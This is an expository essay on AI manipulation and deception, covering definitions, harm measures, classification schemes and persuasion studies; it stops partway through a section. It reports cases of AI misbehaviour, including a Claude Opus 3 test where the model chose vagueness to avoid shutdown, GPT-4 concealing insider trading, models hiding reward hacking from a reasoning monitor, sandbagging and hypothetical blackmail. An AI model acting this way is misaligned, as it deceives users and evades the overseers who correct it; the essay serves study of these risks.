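# Categories of manipulation by AI systems: targets, mechanisms and remedies

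## What manipulation is and how it reaches people through conversation

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. Philosophers have studied it mostly between people, in medicine, advertising, politics and love. AI researchers took up the subject as chatbots began to act as advisers, companions and salespeople. Hundreds of millions of people now deal with AI-generated content every day, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with over 100 expert contributors. Much of this content's influence on people is harmless or even good for them, and researchers disagree about which of it is manipulation.

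Suppose a man in his fifties asks a chatbot whether to take the cholesterol drug his doctor has offered him. The chatbot could estimate his risk of a heart attack with and without the drug, list the common side effects and explain which of his personal details would change the estimate. Or it could describe a father collapsing in front of his children, tell him that people who wait always regret it and urge him to decide tonight. Both answers recommend the drug, and the recommendation may well be right. The man can check the numbers in the first answer and reject the advice if he finds a mistake. The second answer gives him almost nothing to check, and if it persuades him, it does so by frightening him.

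*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. The target is the person whose beliefs, feelings, wants or choices the system influences. Rational persuasion offers the target relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these hold up under the target's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or impairs the target's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

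Small changes to the example illustrate three related kinds of influence. The chatbot would deceive the man if it told him that the drug had no side effects, or if it didn't mention them so that he assumed there were none. Deception means causing or maintaining a false belief, and Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. A true statement can also deceive. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a doctor who does not want to use a scarce treatment on a dying ninety-year-old. The doctor knows that 90 percent of patients survive the treatment, but tells her only that 10 percent die, and she concludes that it is too risky. This is a misleading truth, a true statement that leads the hearer to a false conclusion by framing, selection or implication.

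Coercion changes a person's options rather than their judgement. If the chatbot handled claims for the man's insurer and threatened to cancel his cover unless he took the drug, he might see his situation clearly and still have no acceptable choice. Nudging changes how the options are presented, as when a health app lists "start treatment" first with the box already ticked.

Whether nudges are manipulative is unsettled. Their defenders point out that information has to be presented in some way. A doctor, for example, has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) replies that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door just before it closes. A chatbot also has to put some fact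 first in every answer, and the same reply applies if its developer chooses the order for its effect on users.

A frightening message is not necessarily manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body frighten people, but they are not obviously manipulative, even when they teach the viewer nothing new. A definition of manipulation therefore has to explain which frightening messages are manipulative and which are fair warnings.

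### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Most philosophical definitions of manipulation fall into three families, and three cases are useful for testing them. The first is a subliminal message that makes people want a Coke without their noticing it. (Such messages probably do not work, but suppose this one did.) The second is a guilt trip that everyone can see, such as "after all I have done for you". The third is a chatbot that has no intentions but tends to frighten people because its training rewarded answers that people acted on.

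The most common view is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers subliminal messages and very little else, since the target of a guilt trip does think about what to do. A looser reading equates bypassing reason with hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. AI researchers often take a similar view. Bengio and colleagues speak of influence without the target's "full awareness or understanding", and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert. The qualifier "often" is needed because guilt trips can be open. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation* that people can know exactly what a guilt-tripper is doing, feel guilty anyway and act on the guilt. Some philosophers reply that only the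 manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide that either.

If manipulation is defined by its effect on the target's thinking, a chatbot without intentions is easier to account for, because it does not matter what, if anything, lies behind the message. But the definition is too broad. People accept most of what others tell them without deliberating, and they rely on mental shortcuts all day, often sensibly. The definition would also cover dressing up for a job interview, which is an attempt to influence the interviewer by non-rational means.

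Gorin's deeper objection is that a manipulator can use good reasons. In one of his cases, a person plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. He spends those months earning your trust with sensible advice and sound arguments, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Everything he told you was true, and you had good reason to trust him. Yet if you read about the plan in his diary, you would say he had been manipulating you all along. If Gorin is right, examining the target's reasoning will not catch every case of manipulation, because sometimes the fault lies entirely with the influencer.

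Trickery accounts go part of the way in that direction. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. This explains well what is wrong with the frightening health answer, which produces more fear than the risk warrants and keeps the man's attention on one terrible scene instead of the odds. It also explains why a smoking warning can be acceptable, because the fear fits the danger.

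The trickery account handles the test cases less well. The subliminal message counts as trickery only if a sudden craving for Coke is a faulty desire, which is debatable. Specialists disagree about guilt trips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts them as a success for the account because the target ends up feeling more guilt than is appropriate, while Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, groups them with pressure tactics that the account cannot easily explain. Much seems to depend on whether the target deserves to feel guilty. Noggle's definition excludes the chatbot entirely, because the definition requires an attempt and the chatbot attempts nothing.

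The remaining account treats manipulation as a form of pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The doctor has not lied to him or forced him. On this view manipulation lies between persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts so much that no reasonable person could be expected to resist. The account fits the open guilt trip well but does not cover the subliminal message, because nothing bad happens to someone who refuses a Coke. The chatbot's message that it will be "hurt" if the user logs off can pressure the user to stay whether or not the chatbot can be hurt, though some versions of the account require the influencer to apply the pressure deliberately. Most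 philosophers who appeal to pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate, and few offer it as a complete theory.

### Joining the accounts, or replacing them

An obvious response is to join the accounts with an "or". Zachary Kenton and colleagues did this for language models in 2021, counting influence as manipulation if it bypasses reason, tricks people or pressures them. This has some appeal for a safety team because a broader definition misses fewer cases. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that the joined definition gives one name to problems that need different solutions. A disclaimer may help against hidden influence by revealing it, but there is no reason to expect it to help against a guilt trip, which was never hidden. Klenk's objection is a better reason to specify which kind of manipulation a proposed remedy addresses than to reject the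 definition.

Others have looked for something that all kinds of manipulation have in common. Noggle argued in 2025 that manipulation always works by inducing a mistake. Someone who is tricked makes a mistake of belief or feeling, and someone who is pressured gives in against their better judgement. In the same year, Shlomo Cohen argued that no strict definition is possible and described manipulation as a cluster of features, of which a case can have more or fewer.

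Klenk's own proposal is that manipulators are indifferent. They want their influence to work, but they do not choose their method for its ability to reveal reasons to the target. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this "negligence" and sets two conditions for honest influence: the method reveals reasons to the target, and the influencer would have chosen a different method if it had not. Someone who breaks either condition manipulates. A method can reveal reasons without presenting arguments, since a picture or a display of emotion can also help a person see why to do something.

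All three test cases now count as manipulation. The subliminal advertiser and the guilt-tripper choose their methods because they work. Gorin's liar also counts because, although his advice was sound, he would have given bad advice just as readily if it had earned him the same trust. The chatbot counts if we judge it by the function of its messages instead of its state of mind. It frightens people because frightening messages got results in training, regardless of whether they showed anyone a reason.

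Klenk also suggests detecting indifference by comparing what the system told the user with what it would have told him if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A large gap is a sign of manipulation. The comparison is easy in the cholesterol case, because the answer with the numbers is roughly what an informative system would have produced. It is harder for one of Klenk's own examples, a health assistant that looks through a user's purchases and tells him, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". Whether a blunt but caring adviser would talk like that depends on the user and on what he has asked for.

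One problem with this account is that nobody has yet specified in detail what counts as revealing reasons. It also classes some well-meaning people as manipulative, such as a school cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level because that makes pupils eat it. Klenk also concedes that it might make all generative AI manipulative by definition, if one thinks of a language model as producing plausible text with no regard for truth. The definition would then fail at its purpose, which was to distinguish between the two answers about the cholesterol drug.

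### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Some people reject the whole topic on the ground that a machine cannot manipulate anyone. Their argument is short:

1. Only something that can form intentions can manipulate.
2. An AI system cannot form intentions.
3. So an AI system cannot manipulate. At most, a person can use it to manipulate.

Jongepier and Klenk call the opening premise the general intentionality requirement. They distinguish it from a stricter requirement that the manipulator intend something specific, such as giving the target a false belief. The argument needs only the general requirement. In support of it, Marcia Baron notes that it would be odd to apologise for manipulating someone and add that you had not realised you were doing it. People also blame manipulators, and blame usually presupposes that the person blamed could have meant to do it.

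*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) accepts both premises but argues that a system can have an intention to manipulate through its designer, whose intention shows in the evidence or in the product's stated purpose. Its example is the companion app Replika, whose maker advertised an "actual emotional connection" with the AI. This argument seems right for products that work as their makers planned, but it is less useful when nobody planned the behaviour. For example, some websites test many page designs automatically and adopt whichever sells most, so they can end up with a manipulative design that nobody chose. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) concentrates on cases like this, in which a system learns manipulative behaviour that its designers did not intend. One could still hold the designer responsible for not taking enough care, but that would be a charge of negligence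 rather than intent.

Another reply is that manipulation does not require intention at all. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who showers neglectful relatives with extravagant gifts that make them feel guilty, though she never consciously means them to. Children, too, can be manipulative before they are capable of complicated plans. These cases count against the demanding requirement, but less strongly against the general one, since Joan and the children can form intentions. Dropping intention altogether also means counting some cases as manipulation that are not. In an example from Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, another person triggers in Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early days of an old relationship. The desire bypasses his reasoning completely, yet that person has not manipulated him. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* expresses optimism that the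 intention-free view can be repaired to exclude such cases.

The remaining reply disputes the claim that AI systems cannot form intentions, or at least the sense of "intention" that the argument requires. Klenk points out that goals can be understood in terms of function. In this sense an animal has goals, and so does a recommender system whose "watch next video" button serves to keep people watching. Recent language models make the point harder to dismiss. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a test in which researchers told Claude Opus 3, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to defend its goal no matter what, then showed it messages suggesting that it would be shut down. In its written reasoning, the model considered admitting what it had done, judged that this might lead to its shutdown, and decided to be vague and redirect the managers' attention. A sceptic can answer that the researchers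 supplied the goal and that a written plan is only more text. Even so, the text contains a comparison of two means to an end and a choice between them, which is about all that the functional sense of intention requires.

This reply looks like the best of the three. It leaves out whoever upset Daniel, because upsetting him served no goal, and it includes the chatbot whose training favoured frightening answers. It does not settle who deserves the blame, and settling that probably does require looking at the designers and the businesses that deploy their systems. The dispute changes little for the man with the cholesterol drug. If he decides out of panic, he has lost the chance to weigh the question properly, whatever was happening inside the machine.

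### The interaction channel, the harm and what evaluators measure

An AI system reaches a person through an interaction channel: its messages to that person and those of its actions that the person can see. The channel includes chat replies, spoken answers, notifications and emails, as well as actions that convey a message. For example, Bengio and colleagues mention that an AI agent, a system that can act as well as talk, might order presents for someone or blackmail them. Anything outside the channel is not manipulation. A system that secretly changed a man's dose in the pharmacy's computer could seriously harm him, but it would not have affected his judgement.

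Unlike a poster or a television advertisement, an AI system in conversation can answer the objection a person has just raised and return to whatever seemed to worry them. Jongepier and Klenk list such personalisation among the factors that aggravate online manipulation, since people who know us well have more power over us. They also warn against overrating it, because propaganda has swayed whole populations without being personal. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experimental studies found that tailoring a message to its reader added about 3 percentage points to its persuasive effect, while others found that it added little or nothing.

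Akbulut and colleagues, building on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), divide the harm of manipulation into process harm, the wrong done by the attempt itself, and outcome harm, the damage that follows when a person acts or believes against their own interest. If the man shrugs off the story about the collapsing father, or if the story works and the drug turns out to be right for him, there is only process harm. If the story works and the drug is wrong for him, he suffers both. The honest answer can also end badly if the evidence behind it was mistaken, but he has not been manipulated in that case.

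Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm, meaning that there is always a reason against it, even when other considerations outweigh that reason. Cohen, by contrast, maintains that manipulation is not even typically bad, because so much of it merely smooths over awkwardness between people. The definition of harm also matters in practice. A developer can examine a model's behaviour before release, when no outcomes exist yet, whereas the EU's AI Act bans manipulation only when it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

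Evaluating a model for manipulation, whether by people or automated tests, requires something measurable. Akbulut and colleagues measure process harm by how often a model uses manipulative tactics, which they call its propensity. They measure outcome harm by efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after talking to the model, compared with people who only read information cards. Their definition of manipulation includes the word "deliberately", but neither measurement requires deciding whether the model intended anything.

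Both numbers are proxies. A count of tactics depends on someone's list of what is manipulative, and Klenk doubts that wording alone can reveal manipulation. For example, "you promised to give it to me" may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. The efficacy figure includes people whom the model convinced with good arguments, which is why the study's term for it is persuasive efficacy and not manipulative efficacy. Neither number can replace the other, because in the DeepMind experiments the models' use of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict their success in changing minds. A developer who trains a model to use fewer such tactics has reduced the process harm, but would have to test separately whether people are less likely to be talked into a bad decision.

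## How researchers classify manipulation by AI systems

To stop an AI system from manipulating people, a developer has to know what to change. The problem may be the training data, the reward used in training, the instructions from the operator (the business or person who deploys the model) or users' limited knowledge of the system. Researchers have proposed several schemes for classifying manipulation. The same message often gets different classifications because some schemes are based on how the system works, others on the content of the message and others on its effect on the reader.

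A good test case from *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an assistant that falsely tells a user, "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety." Suppose that the real evidence is a few small trials with mixed results, and that the user hopes the supplement will let her avoid medication.

Shi and colleagues describe three possible causes, and the woman reads the same sentence whichever one applies. The first is a knowledge gap, in which the model has no accurate information about the supplement and produces a plausible sentence from patterns in its training data. The second is agreement, in which the model has access to the mixed evidence but endorses what she seems to believe because training rewarded agreement over accuracy. The third is an aim, such as keeping her engaged, that the assistant can achieve more easily if she believes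 in the supplement.

### Four ways to classify one sentence

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* classifies manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would raise its reward in training. For example, if people give high ratings to welcome news, an assistant trained on those ratings has an incentive to overstate the evidence for it. Incentives tend to be stronger when a system can influence people easily and when training rewards results over a long period, because some effects, such as addiction to a video site, take many recommendations to develop. An incentive alone is weak evidence of manipulation, since many systems never learn to act on the incentives they have. An untrained system with random settings could also manipulate someone by chance.

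In this scheme, a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This criterion is meant to separate reliable patterns from accidents. But the main definitions of intent require knowing what the system expects its actions to cause and how much it values the result, and nobody can observe either directly in a language model.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The woman knows that she is talking to an AI, but probably not that other users' ratings shaped its answer. It is unclear how much she would have to know before the influence stopped being covert, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* finds no general answer. The paper does argue that manipulation probably has to be covert, because influence we know about is persuasion if we accept it and coercion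 if we don't. The open guilt trip is again a counterexample, since it is not coercion.

Judging harm means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The answer did the woman little harm if she would have bought the supplement anyway because of its label, but it may have harmed her a lot if she would have gone to a doctor instead. The comparison is harder for beliefs and preferences, which change all the time without AI and often for the better, so deciding which changes count as harm involves a value judgement. The scheme therefore gives four partial answers about the supplement claim and no rule for combining them into an overall verdict.

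*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* starts from the person. It lists six psychological mechanisms of persuasion and, for each, the features of a model that contribute to it:

- trust and rapport, which flattery and agreeableness can build;
- anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human traits in a machine;
- personalisation;
- deception and lack of transparency;
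- manipulative strategies such as fearmongering and gaslighting;
- changes to the choice environment, such as defaults and cherry-picked facts.

The supplement claim fits at least three of these mechanisms. It is deception if the assistant is faking expertise, trust-building if it is telling the woman what she wants to hear, and a change to the choice environment if it mentions only the successful trials. The paper ranks the mechanisms by how much they inherently damage a person's reasoning, and proposes that developers deal with the worst ones first. Deception and manipulative strategies rank highest. Personalisation ranks lowest, since fitting a sound argument to its reader does not weaken anyone's judgement. A developer would therefore treat the claim as a top priority if they classified it as false expertise, but as a middling one if they classified it as sycophancy (telling people what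 they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests).

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) has a related but narrower scheme, which sorts emotional manipulation by whether it works on emotions, social norms or attention, and by how closely it targets an individual. The scheme covers only emotional manipulation, so a plain overstatement of the evidence does not obviously fit any of its categories.

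Shi and colleagues classify deception only. They also use the word "mechanism", but for the form of the message and not for anything in the reader's mind. The form can be fabrication, omission or what they call pragmatic distortion, which is a misleading truth. "Strong clinical evidence" is a fabrication. Leaving out the failed trials would be an omission, and "several trials have found benefits" could be a misleading truth. (Existing tests concentrate on fabrication.)

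Their scheme also records what the deception is about, which might be the world or the model's own confidence, reasoning, sources, abilities, future conduct or goals. The supplement claim is about the world, but it also misreports the model's confidence if the model had grounds for doubt, and its sources if it cites a trial that never took place. The scheme also records the audience, which can be users, evaluators or the developers who train the model. The most important dimension for choosing a remedy is goal-directedness, meaning whether the system produced the falsehood to achieve something.

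*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 manipulation strategies in three groups. Cognitive strategies distort information, affective ones exploit emotions, and strategic ones hide what the system is trying to do. A judge reads the assistant's reply and the reasoning it wrote beforehand, which is hidden from the user, then scores each strategy from 0 to 10. This reasoning can change the verdict on the supplement claim. If it contains no solid evidence, the claim counts as Fabrication. If it shows that the model knew the woman was wrong and agreed with her anyway, the claim counts as a form of sycophancy. If it contains a plan that departs from what she wanted, while in the reply the assistant says it shares her goals, the claim counts as Tactical Deception.

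The scheme depends heavily on the model's written reasoning. This is a sensible place to look for a cause, but a model may write down no plan, or a plan that does not reflect how it arrived at its answer. Under the scoring rules, the judge also gives points for any planned influence, however weak. One example in the rules is a single extra sentence of empathy, so an assistant that planned to be kind could easily receive a manipulation score.

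### Where the verdicts and remedies diverge

Applied to the three possible causes of the supplement claim, the schemes give roughly these results:

| Cause | Four axes | Six mechanisms | Goal-directedness | 15 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | No intent; perhaps an incentive to sound certain | False expertise | Side effect of training | Fabrication |
| Agreement | Incentive; intent doubtful | Sycophancy | Usually a side effect of training | Sycophancy, if the reasoning shows that the model knew better |
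| Aim of keeping her engaged | Incentive and intent | False expertise, sycophancy or cherry-picking, depending on the wording | Goal-directed | Tactical Deception, if the reasoning reveals the aim |

The six mechanisms barely distinguish an assistant with an aim from one without, because the effect on the woman may be the same. That is reasonable for a scheme that classifies what happens to people, but less helpful to an engineer who has to find the fault.

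The proposed remedies differ too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* recommends changing the incentives, making audits easier and helping users understand how the systems work. Changing the reward should help if the model was agreeing with the user, but not if it lacked a fact about the supplement. Yue and colleagues recommend instructing models to give objective and complete information, and checking operators' instructions for hidden goals. The checks would be a good way to catch an operator who had told the assistant to promote the supplement. Neither step would do much about a knowledge gap, since the model might well follow the instruction to be objective and still repeat the mistake.

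*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* aims to match remedies to mechanisms, but most of the remedies it discusses are general. They include testing models for persuasive ability, hiring people to provoke manipulative answers, instructing the model not to manipulate, training it on feedback from people or other models, and studying its internal workings. The clearest exceptions are classifiers, programs that flag a particular kind of text. Jigsaw, a Google unit, built some that detect fearmongering, scapegoating and the alienation of one group from another. These classifiers are not designed to flag a calm, friendly sentence about clinical evidence, even if it is manipulative.

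Training on human feedback could even make the supplement claim more likely. The paper warns that raters may fail to notice manipulation, or may prefer an answer because it flatters them. If the system made the claim because raters had rewarded it for agreeing with people, more ratings of the same kind would strengthen that tendency.

### Side effects of training and goal-directed deception

Shi and colleagues use "behavioural deception" for misleading output that arises as a side effect of training. Their standard example is an invented citation, which a model produces because training rewarded fluent text that looks like a citation. They use "strategic deception" for output that a system selects because misleading someone serves an objective. This label requires evidence that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading the recipient as a way of advancing that objective,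 and that it chose the output for that reason. One of their examples is Meta's board game AI CICERO, which promised to support allies in Diplomacy while planning to attack them.

Their argument for separate remedies is roughly that nothing in the system depends on a falsehood that is a side effect, whereas removing a falsehood that serves an objective leaves the objective in place. For the first kind, developers can give the model access to the actual trials, train it to match its stated confidence to its accuracy, or stop rewarding agreement. These remedies may not be enough for the second kind, since a model that has learned not to say "strong clinical evidence" could still keep the woman engaged by omitting the failed trials. Developers would have to constrain the objective itself, look for signs that the model's goals differ from theirs, and limit its situational awareness, meaning its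 grasp of facts such as whether it is being tested.

Shi and colleagues add that the two kinds of deception pose different risks as models improve. The training distribution limits behavioural deception, whereas only the model's abilities limit strategic deception.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reach a similar conclusion by considering sycophancy. They think developers can probably deal with sycophancy by measuring it and adjusting the training, because a sycophantic model does nothing to avoid measurement. A model that deceives strategically and can detect when it is being tested might behave well until the test is over. *AI Deception* (2025) also distinguishes hallucination from deception by cause, counting a hallucination as deception when the user's false belief is reliably and causally linked to some benefit to the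 system, rather than coinciding with it by chance. It recommends better data and calibration for hallucinations, and adversarial testing, causal analysis and governance for deception.

This argument is based on the causes of deception, and none of these works tests it by applying the same remedy to both kinds. The closest evidence comes from experiments by Bowen Baker and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues cite. When the researchers made training include a monitor that checked models' written reasoning for signs of exploiting flaws in their reward, the models learned to hide these signs and kept exploiting the flaws. The experiments did not involve deceiving users, but they suggest that penalising visible misconduct can leave its cause untouched.

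Shi and colleagues treat the two categories as ends of a continuum, in which a weak goal might influence an answer without anything like a full plan. They think most current sycophancy is a side effect of training, but a model could also agree with people because it represents agreement as a way to get good ratings.

### Why the two are hard to tell apart

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show how little a single output reveals about a system. The imagined system tosses two coins. One determines whether it says it will trade on inside information, and the other determines whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system says that it will trade and that it won't admit doing so. An evaluator who looked only at these cases would conclude that the system was deceptive, although nothing in it selects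 a false report for its effect on anyone.

Chance also affects what a language model writes. The model scores the possible next words, and the software often picks among them at random, favouring those with higher scores. A model could score "the evidence is mixed" higher than "the evidence is strong" and still occasionally produce the second. Evaluators can detect this by checking the scores or asking the same question many times.

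A consistent preference for the false answer does not prove deception, so Shkolnikov proposes checking whether the model prefers falsehoods only when it benefits from them. A model that has traded on inside information protects its gains by denying the trade, but a model that has not traded gains nothing by falsely confessing. If the model favours the false denial but not the false confession, this is evidence that the advantage of misleading someone affects its choice. In experiments on two families of openly available models, Shkolnikov found behaviour that looked deceptive but lacked the mechanism it suggested. The experiments also gave direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for deceiving them.

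Smith and colleagues borrow a comparison from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape and cannot stop doing so. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent thinks. The dog's behaviour and the poker player's are hard to tell apart by observation alone, but researchers can distinguish them by changing what the other party believes. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it is probably acting out of habit.

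An evaluator could test the supplement claim in the same way, by asking about the supplement as a hopeful user and as a sceptical one, and by comparing products that the operator sells with products that it doesn't. If the overstatement appears only for hopeful users, the model is probably agreeing with the user. If it appears only for the operator's products, that suggests an aim. If it appears everywhere, that suggests a knowledge gap. These results would not be conclusive, because a model might have learned to praise one brand by reflex, as the dog learned to whine.

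Test conditions can also make it unclear whether a model is being deceptive. If the evaluator tells the model to act as an employee of a supplement company, the model may be playing the part of a salesman. If the instructions say that the trials went well, the model may believe this, and its answer would then be an honest mistake. Smith and colleagues find both ambiguities in existing tests of deception and conclude that researchers lack the clearly labelled examples needed to check whether a deception detector works.

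Researchers dispute even prominent cases. Shi and colleagues classify one experiment as strategic. In it, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and hid this from its boss. Shkolnikov objects that the researchers supplied the role and the objective, and that they sampled the model's words with a good deal of randomness. The objection about randomness is serious. The supplied objective matters less for the classification, because a person who deceives on instructions still deceives, and the three conditions do not require the objective to originate in the model. It does matter for the remedy, because if the operator's instructions supplied the aim of selling supplements, the obvious first step is to change the instructions.

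Evidence from inside the model may eventually help researchers distinguish strategic deception from misleading behavior that is a side effect of training. In the side-effect case, the model may represent the correct answer internally. According to Shi and colleagues, a strategic deceiver should also represent what the recipient believes and what the deceiver stands to gain from misleading them. Current methods for reading these representations are imperfect.

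Some remedies work even when the cause of a false claim is unknown. A program that compares the supplement claim with the published trials can catch it whether the model lacked knowledge, was agreeing with the user or was pursuing an aim. The same program would miss "several trials have found benefits", because that sentence is true. Checks on a model's output therefore have to suit the form of the misleading statement, while remedies that change the model have to suit its cause.

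### Five categories and a contrast

For choosing remedies, it is useful to separate how an influence works from whom it serves or reaches. Three categories describe how it works:

- False and misleading information gives people wrong beliefs, through fabrications, omissions or misleading truths.
- Emotional and social pressure makes a choice feel frightening, shameful or disloyal. The assistant might tell the woman that she is letting her family down by not trying the supplement.
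- Flattery and preference change work by pleasing people or by altering what they want. The assistant might praise her for seeing through the medical establishment until she no longer wants a doctor's opinion.

Yue and colleagues group flattery with emotional blackmail because both exploit feelings. Separating the two is useful in practice because people tend to resent emotional blackmail and may complain about it, but often enjoy flattery and rate it highly. A developer who relies on complaints and ratings will therefore miss the flattery.

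Two further categories describe whom the influence serves or reaches. One is steering for a hidden beneficiary, as when the operator earns a commission on the supplement and the woman doesn't know it. The system's wording may be identical to that of an honest mistake. The other is pressure on people who are not users. An AI agent working for the supplement's maker might email a journalist and threaten to embarrass her unless she drops a critical article. She never chose to deal with the system and cannot change its settings. Shi and colleagues list users, evaluators and developers as audiences, so their list does not cover her.

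In capability concealment, or sandbagging, a model deliberately does badly on a test and so looks less able than it is. Shi and colleagues classify this as deception about the model's own abilities, usually aimed at evaluators. It can leave an evaluator with a false belief, but the model deceives through its performance rather than by trying to talk anyone into something. Evaluators need ways to bring out the hidden ability. Yue and colleagues use "Strategic Sandbagging" for a different behaviour, in which an assistant poses as neutral while steering the user towards a conclusion it has already reached.

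One conversation can involve several categories of manipulation. An assistant might overstate a product's trial results, flatter a customer for her independence and falsely warn her that stocks are running out, because the operator earns a commission. Correcting the claim about the trials would leave the flattery, the false urgency and the commission in place. Disclosing the commission would give her a reason to doubt the assistant, but it would not tell her what the trials found.

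## False and misleading information

People choose what to buy, how to vote and which treatment to accept based partly on what they believe. An AI system that gives someone a false belief can therefore change their decision without frightening or flattering them, and they may choose badly even if they reason well from what the system told them.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to vote for a plan to close her town's high street to cars. The best evidence is a one-year trial in the next town. Visits to the shops were 20 percent higher than usual in the summer, but they fell in the winter, and the total for the year hardly changed. Nine shops closed, compared with three the year before. On the other hand, the air was cleaner and cars injured fewer people. The chatbot could lead her to believe that the trial was good for trade in three ways:

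- It could tell her a falsehood, such as "visits rose 20 percent over the year".
- It could omit something, by describing the cleaner air and safer street without mentioning the shops, so that she assumes they did well.
- It could tell her a misleading truth, such as "by August, 20 percent more people were visiting the shops".

Omissions and misleading truths overlap, because the August figure misleads her only as long as she doesn't know about the winter. But an omission leaves in place an assumption she already holds, while a misleading truth gives her a new reason to believe something false. Omitting the closures is deceptive because they bear directly on her vote and she would expect a fair answer to mention them. Not every omission is deceptive, since no answer can include everything.

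### A standard for true but misleading answers

A rule against falsehoods would allow both the omission and the August figure. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a stricter standard based on a statement's effect on the reader's beliefs. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the reader further from the belief she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". In these conditions, she has been given all the relevant publicly available information and enough time to think about it. Tarsney defines manipulation in the same way, with choices in place of beliefs.

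Applying the standard requires no view about what, if anything, the system believes or intends. Nor does a regulator have to decide what is true or good for the reader, because the standard compares the reader's beliefs with her own considered view. Tarsney chose this comparison because he worried about paternalism. If the standard were what the evidence supports, a system might be allowed to hide a vaccine's side effects so that people reached the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe.

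A one-sided but accurate brief is a good test of the standard. Suppose the campaign for the car-free street has a chatbot write a brief in which every statement is true but the winter figures and the closures are left out. Let q be the probability that a reader would give to "the plan will help trade" under semi-ideal conditions, and let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities she gives it before and after reading the brief. On a simple reading of the standard, the brief misleads her if |p₁ − q| > |p₀ − q|.

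Suppose every reader's considered view, q, is 40 percent. The brief did not mislead a sceptic who went from 10 percent to 35, because she moved closer to 40. It did mislead an undecided reader who went from 40 to 65. It also misled a third reader who went from 10 to 80, because she started 30 points from her considered view and finished 40 points from it.

The definition concerns what a statement tends to do, so whether the brief is misleading depends on who usually reads it. This makes it harder for a campaign to know in advance whether its text is acceptable, but it seems right. Someone who has heard only the case against the plan may well be better informed after reading a one-sided brief, and someone who asked for the best case in favour knows to discount it.

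One drawback of judging deception by what readers would believe under semi-ideal conditions is that they may still reason badly. Suppose a man would still believe, after a week of reading, that the council is closing the road to hide a crime. A true statement that makes him doubt this would then count as deceptive.

In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Berger (2026) objects that definitions based on behaviour and its effects cover simple, fairly harmless cases along with the dangerous ones, and give researchers little idea of what to look for inside a model. On Berger's alternative, a system strategically deceives someone only if it believes a claim is false, wants that person to believe it, and acts as it does because it expects this to convince them. "Believes" and "wants" here refer to any states that guide behaviour in the right way, and Berger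 thinks even a thermostat has very simple ones. Berger's standard is more useful than Tarsney's for building a detector, but less useful for protecting readers. A chatbot that confused the summer figure with the annual one would deceive the woman by Tarsney's standard but not by Berger's.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 adults in the UK about 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that was trying to change their mind. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions, and compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In the average condition,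 opinions moved by 9.4 points.

Instructions to provide facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to reframe the issue in moral terms did worse than the plain instruction, and tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

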